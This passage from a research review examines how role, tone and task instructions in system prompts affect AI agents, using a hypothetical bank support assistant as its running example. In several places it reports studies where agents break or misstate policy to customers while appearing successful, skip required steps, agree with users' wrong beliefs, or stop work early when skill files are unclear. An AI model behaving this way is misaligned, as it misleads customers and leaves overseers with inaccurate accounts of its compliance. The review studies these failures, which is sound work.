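The same prompt has a contradiction closer to the division between tone and task. It requires the agent to explain each tool call in one sentence before making it, but also limits output to fewer than three lines and prohibits routine narration of tool use. An agent that needs five tool calls can't follow all three instructions. If a company kept tone and procedure in separate files, the tone team might set the output limit while the procedure team required the explanations. Each team could approve its own file without noticing the contradiction.

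Three limitations make it hard to attribute these faults to structure. Mason analyzed text and didn't measure how the agents behaved. The analysis covered only one prompt of each kind, and the single-block prompt was five to six times as long as the others. Claude Code's prompt also received more scrutiny than the other two. It was the only one to go through the block-by-block comparison, and in a separate exercise ten language models in turn searched it for anything odd, while two searched Codex CLI's prompt and three searched Gemini CLI's.

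That exercise produced 152 further findings, including the lost preferences. In October 2026, Mason corrected the paper to say that nobody had recorded a human verdict on each finding, so the share of real findings is unknown. The models couldn't confirm one another's findings either, because each had instructions not to repeat earlier ones. The prompts date from February 2026, and Anthropic has since shortened Claude Code's.

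The method is still useful for developers. According to Mason, a program that compared topics and checked for conflicts between requirements and prohibitions could detect 20 of the 21 patterns without a language model. The language models' readings cost 27 cents in total, excluding one run on a subscription. The bank could run similar checks after every edit, as long as they cover the assembled prompt and the skill files together.

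### How models resolve contradictions

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) measured how models behave when no reply can satisfy all their instructions, such as when two instructions require different styles for naming a data field. They wrote 1,080 of these scenarios, kept the wording fixed, and changed only how the instructions reached the model. They tested 14 models with downloadable weights and scored almost 1.9 million replies.

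When two contradictory instructions were in one message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model and whether it reasoned before answering. When each instruction had its own message, the range was only 23% to 63%. Dividing a text can therefore change which of two contradictory instructions a model follows, even when the words stay the same, but it can't make the model follow both.

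The first line also had the advantage when both were in the system message, where the second won in only 11% to 36% of cases. If the bank joins its files into one message with the identity file first, that file's definition of a finished conversation would probably beat a contradictory line in the dispute file. Sending the files as two messages would make the outcome much harder to predict. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the later one should prevail, but OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models followed the first of two user messages in 53% of cases, close to a coin toss. (The test didn't include two developer messages or any of OpenAI's commercial models.)

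Where a rule is placed can also affect adherence. In a small side experiment, Huang and colleagues placed contradictory rules in different locations and swapped them to cancel out differences in content. Rules in the system prompt, the project's instruction file and the user's message did equally well, followed by those in tool descriptions and then those in skill descriptions. The experiment covered only four pairs of rules and nine older models, but it is a reason to be cautious about moving an important rule from the main prompt into a skill's description.

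Replies seldom show that anything was wrong. Laddha and colleagues used keywords to count the replies that flagged the contradiction or hedged, and found at most 2.92%.

Contradictions about role and tone are similarly easy to miss. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five small and medium-sized models system prompts with two opposing personas of equal standing, such as one that affirms people's work and one that challenges it. When asked directly whether the personas were compatible, the models raised a conflict in 96% of replies, but in ordinary tasks, half of their replies didn't mention any tension.

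Of the replies to prompts with both personas, 45% took one side, 30% compromised, 23% answered separately for each persona and 2% refused. Of the compromises, 35% leaned toward one persona. Small changes of wording had little effect, but models gave separate answers more often when each persona had its own statement, and took a side more often when the prompt merged the traits into one description. If the bank's brand team asks for a voice that is both reassuring and blunt, customers may get only one of the two.

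Asking the model to watch for contradictions isn't a reliable remedy. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that such a prompt got models to point out conflicts and ask for clarification, but the models also asked when there was no conflict. For a bank with thousands of conversations a day, it makes more sense to remove the contradiction from the files.

### Task success and cost

An agent can follow every instruction without doing its job any better. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), a study from ETH Zurich and the company LogicStar.ai, tested whether instruction files help coding agents solve real problems. The study ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular projects and 138 from smaller ones whose developers had written their own instruction files. The table compares average results on the same tasks with and without a file.

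| Who wrote the file | Tasks | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model | 300 from popular projects | 0.5 points lower | 20% higher |
| A language model | 138 from smaller projects | 2 points lower | 23% higher |
| The project's developers | The same 138 | 2.4 points higher | Up to 19% higher |

The increases in cost were statistically significant, but none of the changes in success was. (McMillan and Mason both cite the study as evidence that such files reduce success, which is stronger than what Gloaguen and colleagues report.)

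The agents did act on the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the higher cost.

In a follow-up with GPT-5.2, the researchers removed the instructions on testing from the model-written files. The cost per task fell from 47 to 37 cents on the smaller projects and from 33 to 28 cents on the popular ones, with no significant change in success. This is some indirect support for loading task instructions only when they are needed, because an agent may act on instructions that don't help with the current job. However, the researchers didn't test moving the instructions to a separate file.

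Better results after a rewrite may also have little to do with the rules' content. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, found that random rules improved a coding agent's performance as much as rules chosen by experts. A company that sees higher scores after reorganizing its prompt should therefore compare the new version with other prompts as well as the old one.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) came closest to testing the effect of dividing a prompt. Two agents worked on tasks from three projects with no instruction file, with the whole file in every request, or with topic-specific files that the agent could choose to open. The table shows how often the finished code passed the project's tests.

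| Agent | No file | Whole file always present | Files read on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, 15 tasks | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, 17 tasks | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the study was so small that it would often have missed even a 30-point effect. In two of the projects, the content also differed, with the files for reading on demand containing about 10 and 18 times as many words as the original. In the third, the text was the same, but Khatri had moved it without dividing it into separate files.

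Results from that third project hint that loading the file on demand may improve adherence. The file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full set an average of 3.67 times per session without the file, 2.44 times with the file always present, and 1.67 times when it could read the file on demand. However, these results come from only four tasks, and Khatri noticed the pattern afterward while trying to explain the running times.

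### The experiment that is missing

A literature search found no experiment that compares two prompts with the same content, one separating stable instructions from those likely to change and the other mixing them. None of the studies above tracks a prompt through a series of rule changes either, although easier maintenance is the main reason developers give for the split.

At the bank, such an experiment could compare the same sentences in three arrangements: mixed together, sorted into stable text followed by task rules in one message, and sorted with the task rules in skill files. It would also need a version divided at random under similar headings, because a gain from the sorted version might otherwise come from the headings rather than the sorting.

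Different people would then make the same 20 changes to each version, such as lowering the dispute limit, changing the night desk's hours and adding a new type of card. After each change, the researchers would test the new rule and rules it wasn't meant to affect, including the tone and the identity check. They would also record contradictions and outdated copies of rules, because dividing the prompt could reduce those mistakes even if both versions performed equally well before the changes.

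Khatri estimated that an experiment would need about 120 to 200 coding tasks to reliably detect a 10-point difference in success rate, and that repeating the same few tasks would help much less than adding new ones.

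## Does changing the role or tone change how well the task is done?

Changing the role or tone can change how well the task is done, sometimes by a lot, and the direction is hard to predict. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, used a system prompt to tell a small Llama model to write like the user's closest friend. With this prompt instead of a plain one, the model's score on school math rose from 39.0% to 64.6%, but its score on medical reasoning fell from 43.4% to 21.7%.

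If text about role or tone changes accuracy, refusals or tool calls, the bank has to repeat its task tests after every edit to that text, even if the dispute rules haven't changed. Microsoft's view that the whole prompt shapes the voice implies that the bank should also check the tone after changing the task rules.

The experiments in this area cover accuracy and refusals but not tool calls, so they can't show whether a friendlier assistant is more likely to skip an identity check.

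### Expert roles and irrelevant details

Telling a model that it is an expert is one of the oldest prompting tips. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve results. Fifteen tested only OpenAI's models, and some didn't compare results with and without a persona, which made it hard to tell what effect the persona had.

They then ran their own test on nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. The 27 tasks contained 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and math, all with answers that a program could check. Each persona had a single attribute, such as "You are an expert in biology" or "Your name is Alexander." The researchers measured three things:

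```
effect(persona, task) = score with the persona − score with no persona
robustness(task)      = the lowest effect among the irrelevant personas
fidelity(personas)    = rank correlation between expected and actual order of scores
```

Expert personas should improve performance or leave it unchanged. They usually did, with scores improving or not changing significantly in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Llama 3.1 70B improved in 37% of tasks when the persona was a focused expert, for example in ancient history rather than history in general. But when the persona was a niche expert, Gemma 2 27B got significantly worse in 22% of tasks, twice as many as it improved in.

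Fidelity is 1 when personas with more relevant knowledge always score higher, and −1 when they always score lower. In many tasks, fidelity wasn't significant because experts in the right field, a related field and an unrelated one scored about the same. On average, accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points with each step from broad to focused to niche expertise, 0.7 points with each step up in the persona's education, and 0.2 points with each step closer to the subject of the task.

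Irrelevant persona details, such as a name or a favorite color, had a significant effect in 14% to 59% of tasks, depending on the model and the detail, and the largest drops were close to 30 points. Bigger models were no more robust. The robustness score exaggerates the problem because it uses the lowest of twelve results (one for each name), which will often be below the baseline by chance. However, the average loss was also significant in a regression across all the irrelevant personas.

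This is awkward for the bank, whose brand team may well want to name the assistant. One of the personas in this test was "Your name is Isabelle", which looks like the safest possible edit to the stable layer. The models tested date from 2024, so the bank shouldn't expect the same numbers from a current one and would have to run its own test.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried to stop personas from interfering with the task. In one method, the prompt said that irrelevant details of the persona should not affect the quality of the answer. In another, the model first answered with no persona and then revised the answer in character. These methods brought the effect of irrelevant details closer to zero in the two largest models but made the smaller models worse.

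Answering first and adding the persona afterward separates tone from task about as strictly as possible, because the first answer doesn't depend on the tone file. But it requires a second call to the model, and the rewrite can change the content, as happened to the employee feedback in Kalami Heris's paper.

### Warm prompts and correct answers

Shi and colleagues tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, using 11 data sets. Four prompts ranged from plain to "deeply compassionate", and a fifth was the closest-friend prompt. The other three tried to limit the influence of warmth, for instance by ranking accuracy above tone and forbidding the model to agree with wrong claims. The table compares three of the eight. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

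| Measure | GPT-4o-mini: plain | Closest friend | Accuracy first | Llama: plain | Closest friend | Accuracy first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School math | 91.5 | 84.6 | 88.6 | 39.0 | 64.6 | 45.3 |
| Factual recall | 73.2 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 82.0 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 74.3 | 57.9 | 79.9 |
| Medical exam questions | 75.6 | 73.2 | 76.6 | 55.0 | 42.6 | 58.6 |
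| Medical reasoning | 60.9 | 63.3 | 61.4 | 43.4 | 21.7 | 46.7 |
| Honesty when pressed to state falsehoods | 12.0 | 44.0 | 66.4 | 50.4 | 38.4 | 84.8 |
| Safe replies to risky requests | 77.1 | 84.6 | 85.9 | 80.6 | 81.7 | 79.9 |
| Not siding with the user's opinion | 6.9 | 7.6 | 11.0 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 22.8 |

On school math, GPT-4o-mini's score fell at every step of the scale, from 91.5% with the plain prompt to 86.1% with the most compassionate one. Llama's score hardly changed along the same scale, then jumped with the closest-friend prompt. Shi and colleagues suspect that this prompt's detailed instructions happened to help a weaker model organize its reasoning, in which case the prompt's warmth didn't cause the gain.

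The scoring method may also explain part of the drop in GPT-4o-mini's factual recall. The test required an exact match with the reference answer, so a chatty paraphrase of the right answer could count as wrong.

These results show what can happen when someone replaces one tone prompt with another, as the bank's brand team would, but they don't isolate the effect of warmth.

Warmth had little effect on agreement with users, because both models already agreed with them nearly all the time. In this test, the user describes their views and the model picks an answer to a question about politics, philosophy or language research. Even under the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini chose the user's view in 89.0% of cases and Llama in 77.2%. Most of the questions are matters of opinion, so the test is a poor guide to how the models respond when a customer gets a fact wrong.

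Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested a case closer to that situation in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They used system prompts to tell GPT-4o, Llama 70B and Qwen 32B to be warm, and added wrong beliefs to factual questions, such as suggesting London when asking for the capital of France. The effects varied across models and tasks, but when users stated a wrong belief, accuracy fell by up to 12 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. A customer who wrongly believes that the bank settles disputes of up to $1,000 on the spot is making the same kind of mistake.

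By contrast, GPT-4o-mini's rate of safe replies to risky requests rose from 77.1% with the plain prompt to 88.3% with the most compassionate one. Text that describes only a manner therefore changed what the assistant refuses, though a company might welcome this change.

An instruction to limit warmth when answering factual questions can also make a model colder toward people in distress. One of Shi and colleagues' prompts told the model to acknowledge feelings in emotional conversations and to avoid "unnecessary warmth" in factual ones. With this prompt, GPT-4o-mini scored 3.35 out of 5 for empathy on questions about mental health, compared with 3.67 with the plain prompt, which banned emotional language altogether. If the bank writes "be brief, except with fraud victims", it should test the conversations with fraud victims too.

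The customer's tone also matters. Shi and colleagues added one emotional sentence to otherwise unchanged questions, and Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. A bank's test set should therefore include messages from upset customers, especially when the edit changes the tone.

### Training a model to be warm

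Most of the published concern about warmth comes from fine-tuning, which changes the model itself by training it further on examples. Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned five models on conversations in which the assistant's replies had been rewritten to sound warmer. Error rates rose by 7.4 points on average, and by 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness.

Shi and colleagues attribute much of the drop in test scores to training on material unlike the tests, rather than to warmth. They fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters on conversations from the same source, using either warm replies or the original ones. Training on the original replies lowered scores about as much as training on the warm ones, or more. The DeepSeek model's math score, for example, fell by 27 points after training on the original replies and 23 after training on the warm ones.

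Ibrahim and colleagues, however, ran their own control by training three of their models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. Accuracy stayed about the same or improved. The two teams used different models and amounts of data, so the disagreement is unresolved.

The training evidence has little bearing on the bank, which writes prompts and doesn't train models. The 7.4-point figure doesn't estimate how much harm a warm system prompt does, and the finding that neutral training also does harm doesn't show that warm prompts are safe. Shi and colleagues' own prompting results include some large losses.

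### A field experiment with 9,586 users

Benchmarks can't show how customers react to a persona. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, studied this on Agnes AI, a Singapore-based chat service that answers questions and makes images, videos, slides and reports. In December 2025, the service randomly assigned 9,586 new users to a relational or a non-relational persona for 18 days. The model and its tools were the same for everyone, and only the system prompt differed:

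| Part of the prompt | Relational | Non-relational |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Nurturing and emotionally intelligent; builds connection | Pragmatic and authoritative; solves problems |
| Voice | Warm, like a trusted confidante | Steady and concise |
| Language | Long, flowing sentences with softeners such as "perhaps" | Short, active sentences without hedging |
| Interaction | Acknowledge the user's intent or feelings before answering; ask how they feel about progress | Give the answer first, then the details; use lists and bold text |
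| Upset users | Apologize, validate their feelings, seek harmony | Stay calm; explain what failed and how to fix it |

Both prompts contain procedures as well as tone, such as "acknowledge, then answer" and "answer, then explain." The relational prompt also includes the instruction to "prioritize de-escalation over being right" when a user is upset. If the bank copied that instruction into its tone file, the instruction could conflict with the dispute limit whenever an angry customer asked for more than $500.

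Users with the relational persona exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages over the 18 days, started 8.1% more sessions and received 12.3% more files. The effects depended on what people had come for. Li and colleagues sorted users by their opening message, which they had written before seeing any reply from the persona:

| Purpose of the first message | Rounds in the first session | Files in the first session |
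|---|---|---|
| Carry out a task | +0.7% (not significant) | +2.5% (not significant) |
| Socialize | +16.0% | +2.8% (not significant) |
| Explore a topic | +15.9% | +18.7% |

Some of these increases are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The tests for counts assume far less variation between users than there was. Users averaged 10.8 rounds each, with a standard deviation of 41.4. When the researchers split the 18 days into three periods and allowed for this variation, the increase in files wasn't significant at the 5% level in any period. However, the increase in rounds over the whole experiment remains significant in a simpler regression.

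The experiment also didn't measure whether the answers were right or the files were any good. More files could mean people got more done or needed more attempts. Since no group had a neutral prompt, the difference may be due to the warm persona encouraging people, the brisk one discouraging them, or both.

The users most like the bank's customers are those who arrived with a task, although on Agnes AI that mostly meant making or editing pictures and videos. Their first session showed no detectable change, but they had 12.2% more later sessions that began with a task. A chat service may be pleased with that, but a bank that pays for every message would want to know whether the first visit had solved the problem.

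### Does a persona last through a long conversation?

A role or tone may weaken as a conversation gets longer, which researchers call *persona drift*. The benchmark results above provide almost no evidence about it, because nearly every question is asked in a single message.

The field experiment offers indirect evidence. Each user had one continuous conversation, and the persona's prompt guided every reply. The relational persona increased the number of sessions by 3.4% in the first six days, 25.4% in the next six and 30.4% in the last six, so its effect on how often people returned did not appear to fade. Its effect on total time spent shrank from 9.3% to 2.6%. But Li and colleagues tracked users' behavior and did not measure whether the replies stayed warm, and with about 11 rounds per user, few conversations were long.

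Other kinds of instruction do fade, such as the comment rule in McMillan's coding sessions and the English-only rule in Kariyappa and Suh's test of Gemma. A language rule is close to a tone instruction because it governs how the model writes, but the user in that test had asked for French, and customers rarely ask a bank's assistant to stop being courteous.

The bank could measure drift by asking the same question as the first, tenth and thirtieth message of otherwise ordinary conversations, then having people who don't know the question's position score each answer for tone and accuracy. It needs both scores because, if a tone prompt changes accuracy, the error rate may change partway through a conversation as the prompt's effect fades.

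### Are the effects small enough to ignore?

A developer might reply that the separation is good enough in practice, and that a team can edit the tone file without rerunning everything, because the average effects are small. Expert roles typically add or subtract about a point, warm prompts do less damage than training a model to be warm, and people with a task to do hardly reacted to the persona in their first session.

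Average scores are a poor basis for judging whether a role affects performance because they can hide large losses on some tasks. With the closest-friend prompt, Llama gained 25.6 points in math and lost 21.7 in medical reasoning, which averages to a seemingly harmless gain of about 2 points.

Each score's range across all eight of Shi and colleagues' prompts is a better guide. The table shows this range as the percentage-point gap between the best and worst prompts.

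| Task | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Medical reasoning | 2.7 | 25.0 |
| Medical exam questions | 3.4 | 19.2 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 4.4 | 22.0 |
| School math | 6.9 | 31.3 |
| Safe replies to risky requests | 11.2 | 6.7 |
| Factual recall | 12.6 | 3.8 |

The reply holds for multiple-choice logic questions on both models, and for medical questions on GPT-4o-mini. It fails for math on both, and for safe replies on GPT-4o-mini. Factual recall was steady on Llama but not on GPT-4o-mini, so a result from one model can't be assumed to apply to another. Both models are also much less capable than those companies use now, and none of the data covers a task like using tools to apply a bank's rules.

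Mild edits usually had less effect than extreme ones, but some still changed the results. For example, replacing the plain prompt with a "helpful and friendly" one raised GPT-4o-mini's share of safe replies from 77.1% to 83.0%.

The bank can still let its brand team own the tone file, as long as every edit triggers the task tests. The bank would need about 700 test conversations for each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in accuracy from 90% to 85%. With only 50, it would usually see no significant difference and might wrongly conclude that the new tone had not affected accuracy.

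## Should task logic be written as outcomes or as steps?

With current models, developers can usually write task logic as outcomes. They still need to spell out a step if the law requires it, if it must come before another step, or if the model couldn't work it out alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both moved toward outcomes in their 2026 guidance and reported good results from shorter prompts. But both companies changed several things at once, and researchers don't seem to have compared the same task logic written both ways at the same length.

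### OpenAI's outcome-first template

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* tells developers to describe the outcome they want and let the model choose the steps. According to OpenAI, older prompts often prescribe the process because earlier models needed more help staying on task. With GPT-5.5, such instructions can add noise, keep the model from finding a better method, or make its answers mechanical.

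In one of OpenAI's examples, which is close to the bank's situation, the goal is to resolve a customer's issue from start to finish. Success means that the assistant decides eligibility from the policy and account data, completes any permitted action before it replies, and reports what it did and what is still blocked. If evidence is missing, it asks for the smallest missing field. OpenAI also gives an example of a long chain of steps: inspect A, inspect B, compare every field, consider every exception, choose a tool, call it, and explain everything. It advises against that style "unless every step is truly required".

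Even the recommended version has one rule about order: the assistant must act before it replies. Otherwise it might tell a customer about a refund that then fails.

OpenAI suggests seven parts for a complex prompt. The table fills them in for the bank.

| Part | What it contains | Example from the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Role | One or two sentences on the model's job | "You are the support assistant of a retail bank." |
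| Personality | Tone and collaboration style | "Be plain and courteous." |
| Goal | The result the user should see | The customer's problem is solved or a colleague has taken it on |
| Success criteria | What must be true before the final answer | The claim matches the payment the customer means |
| Constraints | Limits from policy, safety and side effects | "The largest dispute you may settle alone is $500." |
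| Output | Sections, length and tone | Answers under 80 words |
| Stop rules | When to retry, ask, hand over or stop | Ask for one missing detail, then hand over |

The template has no part for steps. Role and personality get their own short blocks, which fits the idea of a stable layer, but tone appears again under output. Personality also includes what OpenAI calls collaboration style, such as when the assistant asks questions, makes assumptions or checks its work. One sample personality block includes an instruction to make progress instead of asking for clarification if the request is clear enough to attempt. If the bank's brand team copied that instruction, the assistant might file a claim without asking the customer what went wrong.

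An outcome-first prompt needs stop rules because it has no last step to mark when the model should finish. OpenAI's example of a stop rule is itself procedural, a small loop in which the model checks after each tool result whether it can answer the main request with useful evidence, and answers if it can.

For tone, OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* recommends more detail, advising developers to describe the writing choices behind labels such as "friendly" because the labels can be ambiguous. One sample instruction sets an order of actions by having the model acknowledge the user's specific problem before giving the next step.

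### What the shorter prompts show

In a sample of OpenAI's internal coding-agent tests, leaner system prompts improved scores by roughly 10–15%, while total tokens fell by 41–66% and cost by 33–67%. OpenAI calls these ranges directional and tells developers to test the change on their own tasks.

Anthropic made a larger cut, removing over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 (*The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, 2026). It saw no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This is a weaker result than OpenAI's because the scores didn't rise.

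Neither company isolated the effect of replacing steps with outcomes. The table lists the changes each one describes.

| Change | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Less text in the system prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer repeated instructions | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer examples | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer conflicting instructions | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Procedures moved to skill files | Not mentioned | Yes |
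| Fixed rules replaced by the model's judgment | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Steps rewritten as outcomes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Some of the savings are unrelated to style. An agent sends its system prompt with every call to the model, so any cut reduces total tokens. Anthropic also moved its code review and verification instructions into skill files, so part of the missing 80% is now in those files.

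Anthropic's main before-and-after example, Claude Code's policy on comments, also describes the desired code rather than the steps for writing it. The old version set fixed limits on comments, while the new one tells the model to match the surrounding code, which is a standard it has to apply. Anthropic knew the old rule was wrong for some requests but accepted this because older models often wrote incorrect comments without it.

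Contradictions may explain another part of the result. When Anthropic staff read transcripts of their own sessions, they found single requests with conflicting instructions from the system prompt, a skill and the user. One instruction was to leave documentation as appropriate, while another was "DO NOT add comments". Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but this took more reasoning. Deleting one of the instructions would help whether the rest of the prompt described outcomes or steps.

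McCauley and colleagues found that compliance was slightly higher when users described a result than when they named a tool. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison, but the test varied the user's request, not the system prompt.

OpenAI's advice for its next generation of models is less concerned with instruction length. According to *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra follows longer instructions better than earlier models but is also more sensitive to the contents of skill files and AGENTS.md files. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may cause it to pause and stop work early, so OpenAI strongly recommends auditing these files.

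OpenAI offers two prompts to help. The first tells the model to name the skill file and quote the instruction that made it pause or change direction, which would be useful to the bank's developers. The second gives the user's instructions precedence over a skill's, which makes sense for a programmer directing a coding agent. But the bank's users are its customers, and its dispute limit is in a skill file, so a customer could override the limit by asking if the bank used the second prompt.

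### An early comparison of facts and plans

Before any of this guidance, Li, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Cognitive Analysis*, compared "declarative" and "procedural" hints on 32 models and 13 data sets. They had GPT-4 split the solution to each question into the facts it required (the declarative hint) and a general plan without those facts (the procedural hint). They then measured the share of errors that each hint removed:

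```
score = (error rate without hint − error rate with hint) / error rate without hint
```

The facts helped more than the plans on 10 of the 13 data sets, including high school math. The plans helped more on two sets of elementary arithmetic and one of commonsense questions. Giving both worked best on 12 of the 13.

None of the study's hints described a desired outcome, so it does not directly support outcome-first prompts. For the bank, a declarative hint like those in the study would be "the largest dispute you may settle alone is $500", and a procedural one would be "compare the payment with the limit, then decide who handles it". The facts in a declarative hint can also reveal much of the answer. The study is mainly of historical interest because its models, which included Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are long out of date.

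### Methods the model doesn't know

The strongest evidence for written procedures comes from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks. Each combination ran each task three times with skill files and three times without. The files contained general expertise for a class of problems, and the task instructions didn't mention which file to use. The average pass rate rose from 33.9% without the files to 50.5% with them, and every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

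The gains were largest in fields where a model is less likely to have learned the specialist's method. They averaged 28.8 points in natural science, compared with 11.6 in software engineering and 9.7 in mathematics. In a separate test, three agents wrote their own skill files and then worked with only those. They scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no files, partly because they had confidently written wrong information in some files and partly because they never found other files.

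Several things make the average gain hard to interpret. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks that showed no measurable difference between the two conditions, which pushes the average up. They also didn't test irrelevant text of the same length as a control, which matters because Zhang and colleagues had found that random rules helped a coding agent as much as expert ones. Skill files can also contain scripts and reference data as well as steps. In the ten tasks that gained most, the useful content included tuned default settings, the right data source and the required file format. A developer could state many of these as facts or constraints in an outcome-first prompt.

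*Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) attributes 65.7% of the ways skills worked to "procedural anchoring", which roughly means that a file gave the agent a course of action to follow, and only 4.5% to added knowledge. But the overall benefit was small. Agents with skills succeeded 61.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for agents without them.

Long procedures helped less than short ones. In *SkillsBench*, compact and standard-length skill files raised the pass rate by 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones raised it by 0.7. Skills lowered the score on 13 tasks, by up to 7.4 points. Some prescribed an unnecessarily heavy method, some replaced a better one the agent would have used by default, and some relied on a tool the agent couldn't debug. Li and colleagues recommend stating when a method applies and giving a simpler fallback.

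*When Skills Don't Help* (2026) reports a similar problem in offensive cybersecurity. Success rates didn't differ significantly across four conditions (p = 0.71). In one subtask, agents with the fullest skill file succeeded in one of three attempts, and agents with a shorter file succeeded in two of three. The fullest file included a lesson, drawn from a few earlier runs, that pushed the agent toward an unsuitable technique. Three attempts per file are weak evidence, but the bank could make the same mistake by turning one unusual dispute into a general procedure.

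### Do weaker models need more steps?

Some results suggest that procedural instructions help weaker models more than stronger ones. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skill text raised the score of Gemma 4 E4B, a small model, by 14.2 points on one group of tasks, but raised GPT 5.4's score by only 3.1. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) describes a "Prompting Inversion", in which explicit constraints on reasoning that help GPT-4o can hinder GPT-5.

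*SkillsBench* shows a less simple pattern. The weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, gained the least, but GPT-5.5 gained 15.8 or 19.7 points depending on the agent software. The difference may come from what the instructions contain. A strong model needs less help with reasoning, but it can't deduce a laboratory's file format or a bank's dispute limit.

Arbitrary rules like these are also hard for models to use in large numbers. In *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote millions of rules that no model could guess, such as "if X is happy, then X will go to the forest". Models including GPT-5.5 had trouble choosing and combining the right ones from a large pool, partly because abstract rules share few words with the questions they apply to. The bank has to write down its own rules, but it shouldn't make the assistant search through hundreds of them.

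### The right result from the wrong process

An outcome-first prompt works only if the stated outcome covers everything that matters. In regulated work, some duties leave no trace in the result.

In a banking example from *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), two agents file identical disputes for a customer, but only one tells the customer that the bank requires written confirmation and where to send it. Regulation E, the US rule on electronic payments, allows a bank to require written confirmation of an error reported orally, but the bank must state this requirement and give the address when the customer reports the error.

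One study tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in six regulated fields and scored the result and the process separately. Of the 840 runs, 69.3% reached the right result, but only 13.8% did so while meeting all the process requirements. In banking, 132 of 140 runs reached the right result, but only 8 of those followed the required process.

The grading was strict because one failed requirement failed the whole process. A language model judged the wording. An expert reviewed 120 runs that the researchers had used to develop this judge, and agreed with 95.4% of its decisions to fail a process but only 69.7% of its decisions to pass one, so the failure rate is probably not exaggerated.

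The agents had policy instructions and still failed, so writing a step down doesn't guarantee that an agent will do it. The results from Yu and colleagues also show that "the dispute is filed" is a poor success criterion, though they didn't compare different wordings of the requirements.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found the same kind of gap in simulated airline and retail customer service. Depending on the model and the setting, 27–78% of the reported successes involved a violation, such as breaking a policy or misstating it to the customer. All three models had perfect scores for tone, so a company that tests only tone would miss these violations.

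Some skipped steps do no harm. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect outcome scores and found that Claude models often wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which the instructions prohibited. In 11 cases, the agent did arithmetic itself instead of using the required calculator. In one, it correctly wrote that $248 + $259 = $507. A developer could replace the calculator rule with an outcome ("every total is correct") and check the totals.

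Explicit steps also make failures easier to investigate. Leung and colleagues argue that when a plan fails, a written structure of goals and prerequisites shows which prerequisite the agent didn't meet. But this works only if the model correctly judges whether it has met each one, so for high-stakes uses they recommend also checking the actual state of the system.

### Long procedures and nested conditions

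A model can follow a long procedure, at least in some tasks. In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) put whole procedures into system prompts and ran 200 conversations with each. The assistant failed in 11.5% of conversations about booking travel and 0.5% of those about Zoom support, where the procedures had 14 nodes each, and in 5% of those about insurance claims, where the procedure had 55. It failed more often in all three tasks when a separate program fed it instructions turn by turn. The longest procedure didn't have the highest failure rate, so length alone can't explain the differences. A language model graded the conversations, and the study had no outcome-first version for comparison.

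Nested requirements seem to be harder to follow. *IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) has 600 prompts with requirements inside other requirements. At depth 0, the requirements apply to the whole reply. At greater depths, a report might need a summary section with a subsection that must be one sentence containing a certain word. Code checked every requirement.

| Depth | GPT-5.5: every requirement met | GPT-5.5: share of requirements met | Claude Opus 4.6: every requirement met | Claude Opus 4.6: share of requirements met |
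|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.7% | 95.2% | 78.7% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 49.3% | 59.8% | 42.0% | 60.3% |
| 2 | 43.3% | 59.7% | 28.0% | 56.7% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 66.9% | 22.7% | 61.1% |

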